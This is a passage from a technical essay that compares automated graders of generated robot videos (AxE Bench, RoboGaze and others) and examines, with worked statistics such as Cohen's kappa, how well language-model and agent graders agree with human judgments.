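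The paper compares two parts of the process with human judgment. On 578 pairs of event descriptions, the judge agreed with people 87% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (which corrects for chance agreement). People also compared pairs of generated videos and chose the one closer to the reference. Across nine models, the rankings by these choices and by Fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. No other metric in the paper exceeded 0.44. These checks cover the first comparison of texts and the final order of models, but they don't directly show how often the timelines in between describe the videos correctly.

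Evoke Turbo shows why a ranking by events can differ so much from a ranking by a fixed metric. It followed the requested camera path more closely than any other model, with an error of 0.850, but had the lowest Fidelity of all twenty models. Both results can be right, because the camera can move exactly as instructed while the wrong events happen in the scene. PSNR was misleading for a different reason. Among the models that take an image and text, the three with the highest PSNR were among the four whose videos moved least.

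The VLM that writes the timelines and the judge that compares them are both Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, from ByteDance, which also makes Seedance 2.5, one of the models under test. The grader could favor Seedance, but Xu and colleagues report no test for this. Their comparison with human rankings can't reveal it either, because it covers nine open models and Seedance is commercial. Seedance came last of the four commercial models, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule out favoritism, since an impartial grader might have scored it even lower. The four lie within 0.8 points of one another, so even a slight bias could change their order. Grading them again with a VLM from another company would be a fairly cheap way to check for bias.

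#### Scoring a model under changed conditions

The recordings form 981 pairs, each consisting of an original and a variant that changes something about the agent or its surroundings. The variant might use a different object, another order of steps or a new viewpoint. If $f(o_i)$ and $f(v_i)$ are the Fidelity of a model's videos for the original and the variant in pair $i$, then

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i |f(v_i) - f(o_i)|}{\sum_i \big(f(v_i) + f(o_i)\big)}$$

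If the mug clip scores 57.1 and a variant with a paper cup scores 28.6, the Stability for that pair alone is 0.67. Stability is 1 when the two clips in every pair score the same, and 0 when only one clip in each pair scores above zero. The AxE Score is Fidelity times Stability.

The AxE Score multiplies Fidelity by Stability, but Stability also falls when a model is merely weak. Suppose a model reproduces 13% of videos perfectly and fails completely on the rest, with the successes spread at random over originals and variants. Changing the conditions has no effect on this model, but when one video of a pair succeeds, the other usually fails, so its Stability is about 0.13. In general, a model that succeeds at random with probability $p$ has an expected Stability of roughly $p$, so the AxE Score penalizes it twice for the same weakness. Wan 3.0's Stability of 0.55 is far above this level, which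 suggests that its successes cluster on certain tasks. Cosmos 3 Nano has a Fidelity of 1.48, so its Stability of 0.03 is almost no evidence of how it responds to changed conditions. Xu and colleagues decline to interpret Stability for models that score on few pairs, but they still report an AxE Score for each of them.

Grader errors have the same effect. If the VLM describes one video of a pair well and the other badly, the difference counts against the video model. Because the formula uses absolute differences, these errors add up instead of canceling out.

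The method can also work without reference recordings. For an extension called WBench-plus, Xu and colleagues took 289 cases from an existing benchmark in which the model receives several instructions in turn, and added 884 variants. The text of each instruction replaces the reference description, and the time allotted to it replaces the reference interval. Scores were much higher than on the recordings. Kling's Content score rose from 24.56 to 65.89, and Wan2.2 Fun Camera's Fidelity score rose from 2.69 to 34.35, the highest of any model. The tasks also differ, so the change of reference can't explain the whole increase. But a short instruction is less specific than a description of a real video, and an event may satisfy the instruction without matching any particular recording. Fidelity scores are comparable only when they come from the same kind of reference.

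### RoboGaze: specialists and a critic

Both of the previous designs deal with graders that miss faults. *RoboGaze* (2026) concentrates on the equally serious problem of graders that invent them. The system takes an instruction, a first frame and a generated video of a robot, and returns a list of faults without needing a reference recording. In one example, a robot hand passes through a cup. VideoScore2, a trained video grader, gave the clip 4 out of 5 each for visual quality, alignment with the prompt and physical consistency. RoboGaze reported that the hand penetrates the cup between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds, and included an explanation and a severity.

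First, a VLM turns the instruction into an ordered list of subtasks, each with the objects involved, the expected result and a criterion for completion. For the mug, the subtasks might be "reach the mug" and "push it over the edge". Another VLM call describes the first frame, including anything hard to see. The program cuts the video into four-second windows, a VLM notes the actions and progress in each, and the program joins neighboring windows that belong to the same subtask.

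This matters most for long clips. The benchmark includes videos of up to 148.9 seconds, and sampling 16 evenly spaced frames from the long ones misses 68% of the faults that human annotators marked.

For each subtask, a router (another VLM call) chooses up to three of six areas to examine: task progress, consistency with the instruction, object and scene consistency, robot body consistency, physical plausibility, and visual quality. A specialist for each chosen area then searches for five types of fault. One type, which includes the hovering push, covers objects that move with the robot without visible grasp, contact or support, so the physical plausibility specialist doesn't need to infer that it should check contact. For each fault, the specialist reports the type, time span, reasoning, evidence, severity (1 to 5) and confidence (0 to 1).

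A critic then looks at the segment again to check each suspected fault. It accepts the finding, merges it with another finding about the same event, or rejects it because normal behavior explains the frames better. For example, a mug that seems to disappear may just be behind the gripper. The report includes only accepted findings to which the critic assigns a confidence of at least 0.50.

#### What the critic changes

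*RoboGaze* tested its system on 914 clips from five video generators. Annotators marked 1,847 faults in 704 of the clips and none in the other 210, so the correct report for those 210 is an empty one. When a single VLM call reasoned step by step and listed the faults, it returned an empty report for only 17% of the clean clips, averaged over eight VLMs. With RoboGaze, the average rose to 85%, and the best VLM reached 91%. Senior annotators checking one another reached 93% on a smaller set.

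Clean-clip accuracy can't stand alone, because a grader that always returned an empty report would score 100%. The team also measured how many of the severe faults each version found, and took the system apart to see what each component contributes. These results are for one VLM, Gemma4-31B:

| Version | Match with annotators' faults | Severe faults found | Clean clips with an empty report |
|---|---|---|---|
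| Complete system | 57.3 | 91% | 86% |
| Without the notes on task and scene | 50.5 | 86% | 79% |
| Without the router | 52.2 | 87% | 82% |
| Without the critic | 44.1 | 94% | 21% |

The first column is an F1 score built much like AxE Bench's Fidelity, but it grades the grader instead of the video model. It compares the system's report with the annotators' list, whereas Fidelity compares a generated video with a recording. A language model rates how similar two descriptions of a fault are, so part of the evidence for this model-based grader depends on another one. The other two columns don't involve that language model, and three senior annotators who rescored part of the data by hand found a similar lead over the strongest rival system.

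Without the critic, the specialists are nearly useless on clean clips, probably because false alarms add up over many examinations. For example, a clip with four subtasks might get up to twelve examinations, three for each subtask (an illustrative number, not one from the paper). If each examination wrongly reported a fault 12% of the time, independently of the others, only 22% of flawless clips would pass. For 86% to pass, that rate would have to fall to just over 1%. The same calculation applies to HarnessEval-W and any other grader that runs many checks on one clip.

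The critic also throws out some real faults, lowering the share of severe faults the system finds from 94% to 91%. Very roughly, on this benchmark, the system with the critic clears 137 more clean clips and misses 17 more of the 558 severe faults. Someone comparing video models probably wants the critic, because false alarms would otherwise obscure the differences between them. But for screening clips before a robot learns from them, it may be preferable to leave the critic out and lose more good clips in order to catch the extra 3% of severe faults.

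To test whether RoboGaze needs its many separate calls, the team gave a single call to Gemma4-31B everything RoboGaze has, including the list of fault types and the definitions of severity. Clean-clip accuracy rose substantially, to 58%, but remained well below RoboGaze's 86%. A list of possible faults helps a VLM recognize one, but it can also prompt the VLM to report faults that aren't there.

#### Where it can break

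Every component of RoboGaze is the same VLM with different instructions. The critic re-examines the frames, but if the VLM can't make out a one-centimeter gap, neither the specialists nor the critic will detect it, and RoboGaze has no tracker or depth estimator to supply the missing information. The remaining errors are consistent with this limitation. They concentrate in physical plausibility and visual quality, where the team suggests that 3D or pixel-level measurements are needed. However, human annotators also disagree most in these two areas, so some clips may not contain enough information to settle the score.

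The router could also cause the system to miss faults. If it doesn't choose physical plausibility for the push, the relevant specialist never checks the gap. However, the system found 91% of severe faults with the router and 87% without it, so the benefit of focus seems to outweigh the harm from an occasional wrong choice.

The system can report only the fault types on its list. To test the list's coverage, the team had annotators describe the faults in 40 clips in their own words, without seeing the list. Of the 96 faults they described, 92 fit at least one type. Inconsistent light and shadow was the recurring omission. The list also has three types for cases where the frames don't show whether there is a fault, such as when an object is hidden at the crucial moment. This is sensible, because a grader without such an option has to call an unreadable clip either good or bad.

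RoboGaze doesn't turn its reports into a score for a video model, so a benchmark that uses it needs a rule for doing so, such as taking the share of clips with no severe fault. The reports are useful for choosing between clips. The team produced six versions of each of 40 scenes and had RoboGaze rank them. Annotators judged 80% of the clips in the higher-ranked half usable, compared with 65% when VideoScore2 did the ranking. An empty report means only that the VLM detected no faults in the frames it received, so a robot may still be unable to carry out the movement.

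### What the model decides and what the formula decides

| Decision | HarnessEval-W | AxE Bench | RoboGaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to check | Parent agent, case by case | VLM, by listing its doubts | VLM router, from a fixed list |
| What evidence to gather | Sub-agents choose the tools | Always object outlines from SAM | Always another look at the frames |
| Whether a finding stands | Parent agent | VLM, when it revises its draft | Critic, with a cutoff of 0.50 |
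| How findings become a result | Parent agent | Formula | A list of faults, with no overall score |

The division between model and formula isn't always as clear as the table suggests. RoboGaze's cutoff is a fixed number, but it applies to a confidence value that the critic generates, so a VLM that routinely reports 0.9 would make the cutoff irrelevant. AxE Bench's judge decides whether two descriptions match, and every score except Timing depends on that decision.

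Because AxE Bench computes its scores with a formula, anyone who has its timelines can change the rule and recompute all the scores without running the VLM again, for example if they think that a tIoU of 0.5 is too strict or that the push should count double. They can also be sure that the same rule applied to every model. With HarnessEval-W, a reader who disagrees with how the parent weighed the early movement of the mug can dispute that verdict but has no rule to change. A combined approach could let an agent choose questions to suit the case and then use a published rule to turn the sub-answers into a score, for example by failing every rollout in which an effect comes before its cause.

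Formulas can also produce wrong scores, usually because of mistakes in the code that applies them. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a bug in its own test program for V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. The program averaged the losses for each section of a video, but it included the zeros that filled unused places. Suppose a short clip has three sections with a loss of 0.8 each and one unused place. The average comes out as 0.6 instead of 0.8, so the model appears to do better on that clip than it did. Someone found the bug by reading the code. A bug like this can go unnoticed for a long time, but the corrected program can rescore every clip, while there is no comparable fix for a parent agent that weighed the evidence oddly in some of its verdicts.

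For the hovering push, though, the choice of formula matters less than whether a model detects the fault, which all three designs depend on. HarnessEval-W catches it if the parent agent includes a question about contact and a sub-agent measures the contact correctly. AxE Bench catches it if the VLM flags its own first description as doubtful or detects the gap on the second viewing. RoboGaze has a category for this fault, but a specialist still has to detect the gap and the critic has to confirm it.

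## How closely graders agree with people

Benchmark makers normally validate a grader's findings, such as that the gripper never touches the mug, by comparing them with human judgments. People label a sample of the clips without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the makers count how often the grader matches these reference labels. The result is often a single percentage, around 80 or 85, which either a good grader or a nearly useless one could get.

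### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a person and a grader each judge 200 rollouts of the mug push. Each passes 90% of the clips, and they agree on 85%. Only one set of counts fits:

| | Person passes | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 165 | 15 |
| Grader fails | 15 | 5 |

The person found 20 bad clips, and the grader caught 5 of them. It also failed 15 clips that the person considered fine. A program that passed every clip would have agreed with the person 90% of the time, more often than the grader did.

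Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is how often the two would agree if each kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts at random. In the example, both would pass a clip 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail it 1% of the time, so $p_e$ is 82% and kappa is 0.03/0.18, or 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is what the program that passes everything scores.

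When one verdict is rare, a respectable kappa requires very high raw agreement. In *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), two auditors checked about 300 of the video benchmark's questions. The rejection rate was 7.8%, and the auditors' kappa was 0.78. If each auditor rejected questions at about that rate, they would agree on 86% by chance, so they must have actually agreed on roughly 97%.

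Kappa also depends on how common the faults are, so it is hard to compare across benchmarks. If half the clips are bad, a grader that catches 80% of bad clips and wrongly fails 10% of good ones agrees with the reference labels 85% of the time and has a kappa of 0.70. If only a tenth are bad, the same grader's agreement rises to 89% but its kappa falls to 0.53. The four counts in the table are more useful than agreement or kappa, because a reader can calculate both from them and see which kind of mistake the grader makes.

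### Twenty-one judges on text

The broadest evidence on agreement comes from text. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models from nine providers as single-pass judges, collecting about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons between two answers, in which human experts had picked a winner or declared a tie.
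- JudgeBench supplied 350 items, with labels for objective correctness instead of preference.
- RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

Models with built-in reasoning ran with it suppressed, so the results don't cover judges that reason at length, let alone agents. The table shows five of the 21. "Exact match" is the share of verdicts that agree with the reference label.

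| Judge | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

Norman and colleagues call the difference between exact match and kappa "kappa deflation". On MT-Bench, it averaged 38.6 percentage points and was at least 33.8 points for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement and conclude that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

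Chance agreement can't explain the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48. The reported chance rate on MT-Bench is about one third, because the benchmark has three labels in roughly equal numbers. At that rate, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require a chance rate of 71%.

Exact match and kappa probably differ because they cover different comparisons. Exact match, as the study defines it, leaves out every comparison that people labeled a tie, while kappa seems to include them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a kappa of 0.511 and a chance rate of one third imply about 67% agreement across all comparisons, compared with 84.9% when ties are excluded. By this estimate, excluding ties accounts for about 17.5 points of the 33.8-point gap between the judge's exact match and kappa, and kappa's correction for chance agreement accounts for the other 16.3. These numbers would fit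 a judge that recognizes only about a third of the ties.

When both figures do come from the same items, the gap has a simple form:

$$p_o - \kappa = \frac{p_e}{1-p_e}\,(1 - p_o)$$

With two equally common labels, $p_e$ is one half and the gap equals the judge's error rate. RewardBench, where the label is which of two answers is better, comes close to this. The judges were wrong on 8.8% of its pairs on average, and the average gap was 10.2 points. The formula also contradicts the study's remark that balanced labels raise chance agreement. Chance agreement is 33% with three equally common labels, but it was 82% in the lopsided mug example.

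So "deflation" is a poor measure of how much raw agreement overstates a judge's ability, at least on MT-Bench. The kappas still matter if a benchmark has to detect when two outputs are equally good, and values between 0.38 and 0.51 are reason for caution. If it only has to identify the winner when there is one, the tie-free figures are more relevant. With two balanced labels, they would correspond to kappas between about 0.58 and 0.70.

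The study's more important finding, to my mind, is how poorly agreement carries over from one task to another.

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Some of this is noise, since the kappas of all 21 judges on MT-Bench are within 0.135 of each other, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. But Llama's exact match also fell from 84% to 66%, which is too large a drop to be noise. Predicting which answer people will like is evidently a different skill from telling which answer is correct. A benchmark maker who wants to use a judge on robot videos therefore has to validate it on that task.

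Kappa can also fail completely on RewardBench. The standard way of loading the data for this kind of test puts the better answer first in every pair, so the reference label is always "first". A judge's chance agreement then equals its actual agreement, and kappa is 0 however accurate the judge is. After Norman and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

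### A video judge that nearly matches people

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video models respond to a change in their instructions. Each of the 319 cases has one starting frame and two prompts that differ in a single physical detail, such as braking gently or braking hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the two resulting videos by answering yes-or-no questions about whether each video shows the right action, obeys physics and keeps the scene stable, and whether the two outcomes differ in the direction physics predicts.

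On 421 samples with human labels, the judge agreed with people on 82.3% of decisions, averaged over the types of question, while people agreed with one another on 84.0%. If each sample counts as one decision, the judge's figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the difference between the two rates is not statistically significant.

Cai and colleagues report only this average, without a kappa or a breakdown by question, and they don't describe the annotators. The breakdown matters because pass rates differ so much between questions. Across the nine video models, the judge passed only about 25% of pairs on whether the outcomes differed correctly. If people pass about as few, a program that always answers "fail" would agree with them 75% of the time on that question. The judge's 82.3% would then mean a kappa of 0.53, and the human figure would mean 0.57. On a question where half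 the videos pass, the same percentages would give 0.65 and 0.68. These are decent values, but a judge could also average 82.3% by doing very well on scene stability and poorly on outcomes.

Instead of prompting a general-purpose VLM, researchers can train a judge on human labels. *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) collected 67,000 labels on videos from 14 models and used them to train a small judge with 2 billion parameters. The judge predicted violations such as objects changing size with 8.6% higher average accuracy than GPT-4o. Such a judge takes little compute to run, and its makers can freeze it. But it learned from the mistakes of the generators available at the time, and newer generators may make different ones, so a good validation result from 2025 should be repeated on current videos.

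### Agreement on clips and agreement on rankings

A grader can misjudge many individual clips and still rank models correctly. Suppose 60% of model A's clips and 40% of model B's are good, and the grader gets a random 20% of its verdicts wrong. A's measured pass rate will be about 56% and B's about 44%. The errors shrink the gap but don't change the order, and a few hundred clips per model are usually enough to establish that order.

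A grader can also be right about most clips and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose A's true pass rate is 60% and B's is 64%. The grader judges every clip correctly except 10% of A's, which it passes when they should fail. A then scores 70% and ranks above B, even though the grader judged about 95% of all the clips correctly. Errors that favor one model don't cancel out in an average the way random errors mostly do.

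*WorldReasonBench* tests whether generated videos show a plausible continuation of a scene, and includes a preference set for testing video judges. Fifteen trained annotators rated 1,432 videos from 11 generators on reasoning, temporal consistency and looks, with at least two annotators per video. Wu and colleagues used the weighted ratings to derive preferences for 5,969 pairs of videos, each pair made from the same case.

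When people preferred one of two videos, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B chose the same one 74.4% of the time, the highest rate of any judge. GPT-5.4 agreed with people 71.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash 63.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges received different numbers of frames, so the differences between them may not be due to the models alone.

These averages cover pairs that vary widely in difficulty. When the human scores differed by more than 1.5 points on the five-point scale, the judge that Wu and colleagues used for their ranking agreed with people 89.1% of the time. When the scores differed by 0.5 or less, agreement fell to 47.5%. Ties may explain part of the drop, since they all fall among the close pairs and the judge gives fewer ties than people do. The team also removed many of the easiest pairs, keeping only 15% of those more than 3 points apart. Every judge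 would probably have agreed with people more often if they had kept them all, so an agreement figure depends on the choice of test pairs as well as on the judge.

Agreement with people also varies by subject. With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, it was between 74% and 78% in three of the four categories but only 65% in the fourth, where a video has to preserve or correctly change information such as text and numbers.

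The team ranked the 11 generators once from the human preference labels and once from the judge's. They also ranked them with a question-based grader, in which a VLM answers five to seven prepared questions about each clip and a language model compares its answers with a key. The table shows the six commercial entries, which all three methods placed above the five open models.

| Generator | People | Judge comparing pairs | Question-based grader |
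|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Kling | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Wan 2.6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Sora 2 (8 seconds) | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Sora 2 (12 seconds) | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.804 between people and the judge that compared pairs, although the ranks they list give 0.76. A ranking that put the commercial models above the open ones and then shuffled each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.75 with the human ranking. Among the six commercial entries alone, the judge's order has a correlation of −0.37 with the human order, so it would have been a poor basis for choosing between them. The team suspects that the judge favored the Sora clips because it received 8 frames from every video regardless of length, and frames from a longer clip show more events.

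The question-based grader did much better, with a correlation of 0.955 overall and 0.83 among the commercial entries. This is good evidence in its favor, but the test used only 80 cases per generator, and the commercial scores, apart from Seedance's, are too close together to rank. The exponent used in the scoring formula was also the best of those the team tried on these same generators.

A high correlation between rankings doesn't show that a grader measures the right thing. When Qwen3.5-27B scored clips one at a time, its scores had a correlation of about 0.63 with human scores for single videos and 0.97 when averaged by generator. Counting only the reasoning rating, one of three the model gave, produced a correlation of 0.982, and counting only the rating for looks produced the same figure.

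Generators that made attractive videos also tended to get the events right, so almost any measure of quality would rank them correctly. A judge that scored only beauty would therefore have passed this test. It would rank a new generator too high if that generator made beautiful videos of mugs that slide away before anything touches them, and the validation would not have revealed the problem. The same caution applies to AxE Bench's high rank correlation with human choices. To show that a grader detects missing contact, its makers need individual clips labeled for contact, including enough where contact is missing.

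### What human agreement can and can't show

Validation studies often treat the rate at which people agree with each other as the upper limit for a grader's agreement with people. If two people agree on 84% of decisions and the grader agrees with people on 82%, the grader seems to have almost no room for improvement.

This is a mistake about what limits agreement. Assume that every decision in *What-If World* has a right answer, that all annotators are equally accurate, and that their errors are independent. If $a$ is the accuracy of one annotator, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

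$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.84$$

This gives each annotator an accuracy of about 91%. A perfect grader would agree with a single annotator 91% of the time, well above the supposed ceiling of 84%. On the same assumptions, the judge's 82.3% agreement implies an accuracy of about 89%, roughly 2 points below a single annotator and 11 points below a perfect grader.

A judge that matches one annotator doesn't necessarily match a panel. Under these assumptions, the majority vote of three annotators would be right about 98% of the time. The *WorldReasonBench* ratings show a similar effect. The rankings of two individual annotators had an average correlation of 0.78, but the averaged scores had a reliability of 0.94, where 1 would mean that differences between raters no longer affect the result. The best judge that scored clips one at a time reached a correlation of 0.655 with those averages. Comparing this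 with 0.78 understates how far the judge falls short of a single annotator, whose ratings would probably correlate more strongly with the average than with another individual's ratings.

The calculation is also unreliable if the grader and the annotators make the same mistakes. People watching at normal speed may miss a one-centimeter gap between gripper and mug, and so may a VLM that receives 8 frames. Both then pass the clip, and the validation counts this as a success. A grader that tracks the objects and finds the gap would be marked wrong. As graders improve, a larger share of their disagreements with people will be of this kind, so it makes sense to have a second group of people examine the disputed clips frame by frame before counting them as grader errors.

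With near-human agreement, a benchmark maker can replace one annotator with the grader on clips like those in the sample and expect a similar number of errors. But the grader may make different errors, and these may favor particular models in a way that an annotator's wouldn't.

The reference answers used to test graders can also be wrong. A VLM wrote the questions and answers for *WorldReasonBench*. Auditors checked about 300 of the more than 2,000 questions and rejected 7.8% of those they checked. Many of the unchecked questions probably have similar faults.

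Human labels are least reliable where even experts have trouble telling good from bad. Suppose experts have labeled the better research proposal in each of 100 pairs. A model matches their labels on 60 pairs, and a second group of experts matches them on 75. If each proposal in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, kappa is 0.20 for the model and 0.50 for the second group.

With only 100 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so this result would be barely distinguishable from guessing. If a newer model then scored below 50%, poor judgment or bad luck would be a more likely explanation than the model knowing better than the experts. A perfect judge would match the labels as often as the labels are right, so it could score below 50% only if most of them were wrong. The labels can't show how good the experts are, because that would require someone to carry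 out the proposed research and see which project was worth more.

For some faults in video, simulation is a cheaper way to get labels, and those labels don't depend on anyone's eyesight. For example, a benchmark maker can simulate a robot arm that stops one centimeter short of a mug, make the mug slide anyway, and render the scene as a video. The maker then knows the correct verdict in advance and can narrow the gap step by step to find out where the grader, or a person, stops noticing it.

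## Whether gathering evidence makes a grader more accurate

A fair test of an agent grader has one model grade the same outputs with and without tools, then compares both sets of verdicts with reference labels. Few such tests exist for video. RoboGaze outperforms single calls to the same VLM because it divides up the work and rechecks the findings, not because of measurement tools. Most direct comparisons test graders of software and research agents, which write code, edit files or search the web.

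These results apply only partly to video, because a grader has nothing to inspect beyond the generated clip itself. The findings on how well models choose where to look, interpret what a tool returns, and reach a verdict from the evidence should still apply.

### Finding the right file

In 2024, Zhuge and colleagues built DevAI, a set of 55 programming tasks with 365 requirements, such as saving a chart in a named folder. Three code-writing agents attempted the tasks. Three experts, who also co-wrote the paper, judged every requirement separately, then debated their differences until they agreed.

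The agent grader maps the project's files, finds and reads the ones that a requirement mentions, and uses a language model to judge whether the requirement is met. If it has a log of the work, it also picks out the relevant steps. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the consensus when the automatic graders had no logs.

| Code-writing agent | Always answering "not met" | Single-pass judge | Agent grader | Average expert alone |
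|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 78% | 84% | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-Pilot | 55% | 65% | 84% | 85% |
| OpenHands | 57% | 60% | 90% | 86% |

The first column follows from the experts' verdicts, because they found only 22% to 45% of the requirements met. On OpenHands, the single-pass judge barely beat a program that rejects everything. The judge's pass rate implies a kappa of about 0.11, compared with 0.80 for the agent grader. On MetaGPT, the two graders differ by only 4 points in raw agreement, but their kappas are about 0.52 and 0.68.

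Zhuge and colleagues also added the grader's parts one at a time, testing each version on OpenHands' work. Agreement was 65% with the question alone, 76% with the map of the project, 82% when the grader could read files, and 90% when it first located the relevant ones. The last step narrowed what the grader read without giving it a new source of information. This is the part of the result most likely to carry over to video, where a grader has to pick the few frames that show the moment of contact.

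Other additions didn't help. A search tool that fetched snippets of code lowered agreement from 90.4% to 86.1%, or about 16 requirements. A memory of earlier verdicts lowered it from 88.5% to 88.0%, or two requirements, which is too few to show that memory does harm. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that one wrong verdict led to others, because a grader that had passed one requirement was more likely to pass the next (a form of confirmation bias). This explanation is plausible.

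The logs are a better example of evidence that can make a grader less accurate. They raised the single-pass judge's agreement on OpenHands from 60% to 71%, but lowered it on MetaGPT from 84% to 69%. The agent grader, which reads only selected steps of the log, had its agreement change by less than 4 points on each of the three systems.

### The same model with and without tools

DevAI covers one kind of work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 155 tasks and 516 recorded agent attempts across web research, file and database work, and office software. For the last two, a program replays each attempt to restore the files, database or desktop as the agent left them. The single-pass judge reads only the record of the attempt, while the agent grader can also inspect the result.

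The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of passed attempts that deserved to pass) and recall (the share of attempts deserving a pass that received one). The first column shows the F1 of a grader that passes every attempt, calculated from the published error rates.

| Area | Always "pass" | GPT-5-mini, without → with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 62.0 | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 |
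| Databases | 63.9 | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |
| Slides | 66.7 | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
| Text documents | 66.7 | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 66.7 | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |

With web research included, the average gain was about 13 points for both models. That average weights each area equally, although office software accounts for only 104 of the 516 attempts. Weighted by attempts, the gain was roughly 10 points for GPT-5-mini and 14 for DeepSeek.

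The gain on slides is large because the record lists clicks and keystrokes but doesn't show the finished slide. Looking at the slide mostly helped GPT-5-mini confirm success. The share of good attempts it passed rose from a third without tools to 71% with them, while the share of bad attempts it passed hardly changed (14% and 16%).

Tools can help a grader recognize good attempts while it still passes many bad ones. On file tasks, tools raised the share of good attempts that DeepSeek passed from 70% to 91%, but it still passed 49% of the bad ones. On web research that required many steps, tools cut the share of correct items it wrongly failed from 49% to 17%, but raised the share of incorrect items it wrongly passed from 21% to 36%. A grader with these errors would give a weak video model too much credit, even though the grader's F1 had improved.

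In Shi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro without tools averaged 75.1, above GPT-5-mini with tools (72.4) and a little below DeepSeek with tools (77.3). These scores are closer than one would expect from their claim that agent graders consistently beat the best single-pass judges. A benchmark maker can therefore get much of the benefit of tools by switching to a stronger model. In a smaller test of four more models in three areas, tools helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks.

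Shi and colleagues also sorted the errors that DeepSeek still made with tools. In each of the seven areas, 78% to 100% of these errors came after the grader had called a suitable tool and then misread the output or drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one case, the task was to move every file with duplicate content into a new folder. The grader found seven pairs of duplicates, with one copy of each still in the old folder. It considered the correct reading of the task, under which the attempt failed, but passed the attempt because it judged a looser reading defensible.

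Giving the grader more material didn't reliably help either. The grader could inspect office documents through a text description of the screen, a screenshot, or both. On text documents, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 76.9 with the screenshot alone to 54.5 with both, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 91.7 to 66.7. There were only 24 attempts on text documents, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A video grader that receives frames, object tracks and depth maps together could run into the same problem.

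### When the evidence is already in the text

Agent graders have less of an advantage when the material they grade already contains most of what they need. You et al. compared five agent graders with three reasoning judges that run no separate checks, on three benchmarks in which a grader picks the better of two answers. They took some scores from earlier papers and ran the missing tests themselves. All eight graders use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

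| Grader | Runs checks? | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Yes | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Yes | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Yes | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

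On RM-Bench, which tests whether graders notice subtle errors despite differences in style, four of the five agent graders scored below all three non-agent graders. The exception, TIR-Judge, learned to use tools through training, so its lead may come from the training as much as from the tools. It beat the best non-agent grader by 12 points on code, where a tool can run the program, but also by 11 points on chat, where a tool can check much less.

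The comparison is weak evidence that gathering evidence itself doesn't improve accuracy, because the graders also differ in their underlying models and training. You et al. similarly note that the benchmarks reward choosing the better text and only partly test the search for missing facts. But a generated clip is more like these fixed texts than like a folder of files.

Even so, a model can easily overlook a fault in a text it has received in full. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took records and reports from research agents and inserted one fault into a copy of each, making 472 pairs. A judge without tools scored the two versions separately and succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best success rates were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in tool use, and 47.5% for faults in the final report.

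These figures count a tie as a miss, so they don't mean that the judges did worse than a coin flip. Two long records that differ in one step will often get the same score. Qwen3-32B's success rate of 0% on reasoning is much more likely to reflect ties than a preference for faulty records. The result still matters for a benchmark, because a grader that gives a sound and a faulty output the same score can't distinguish them.

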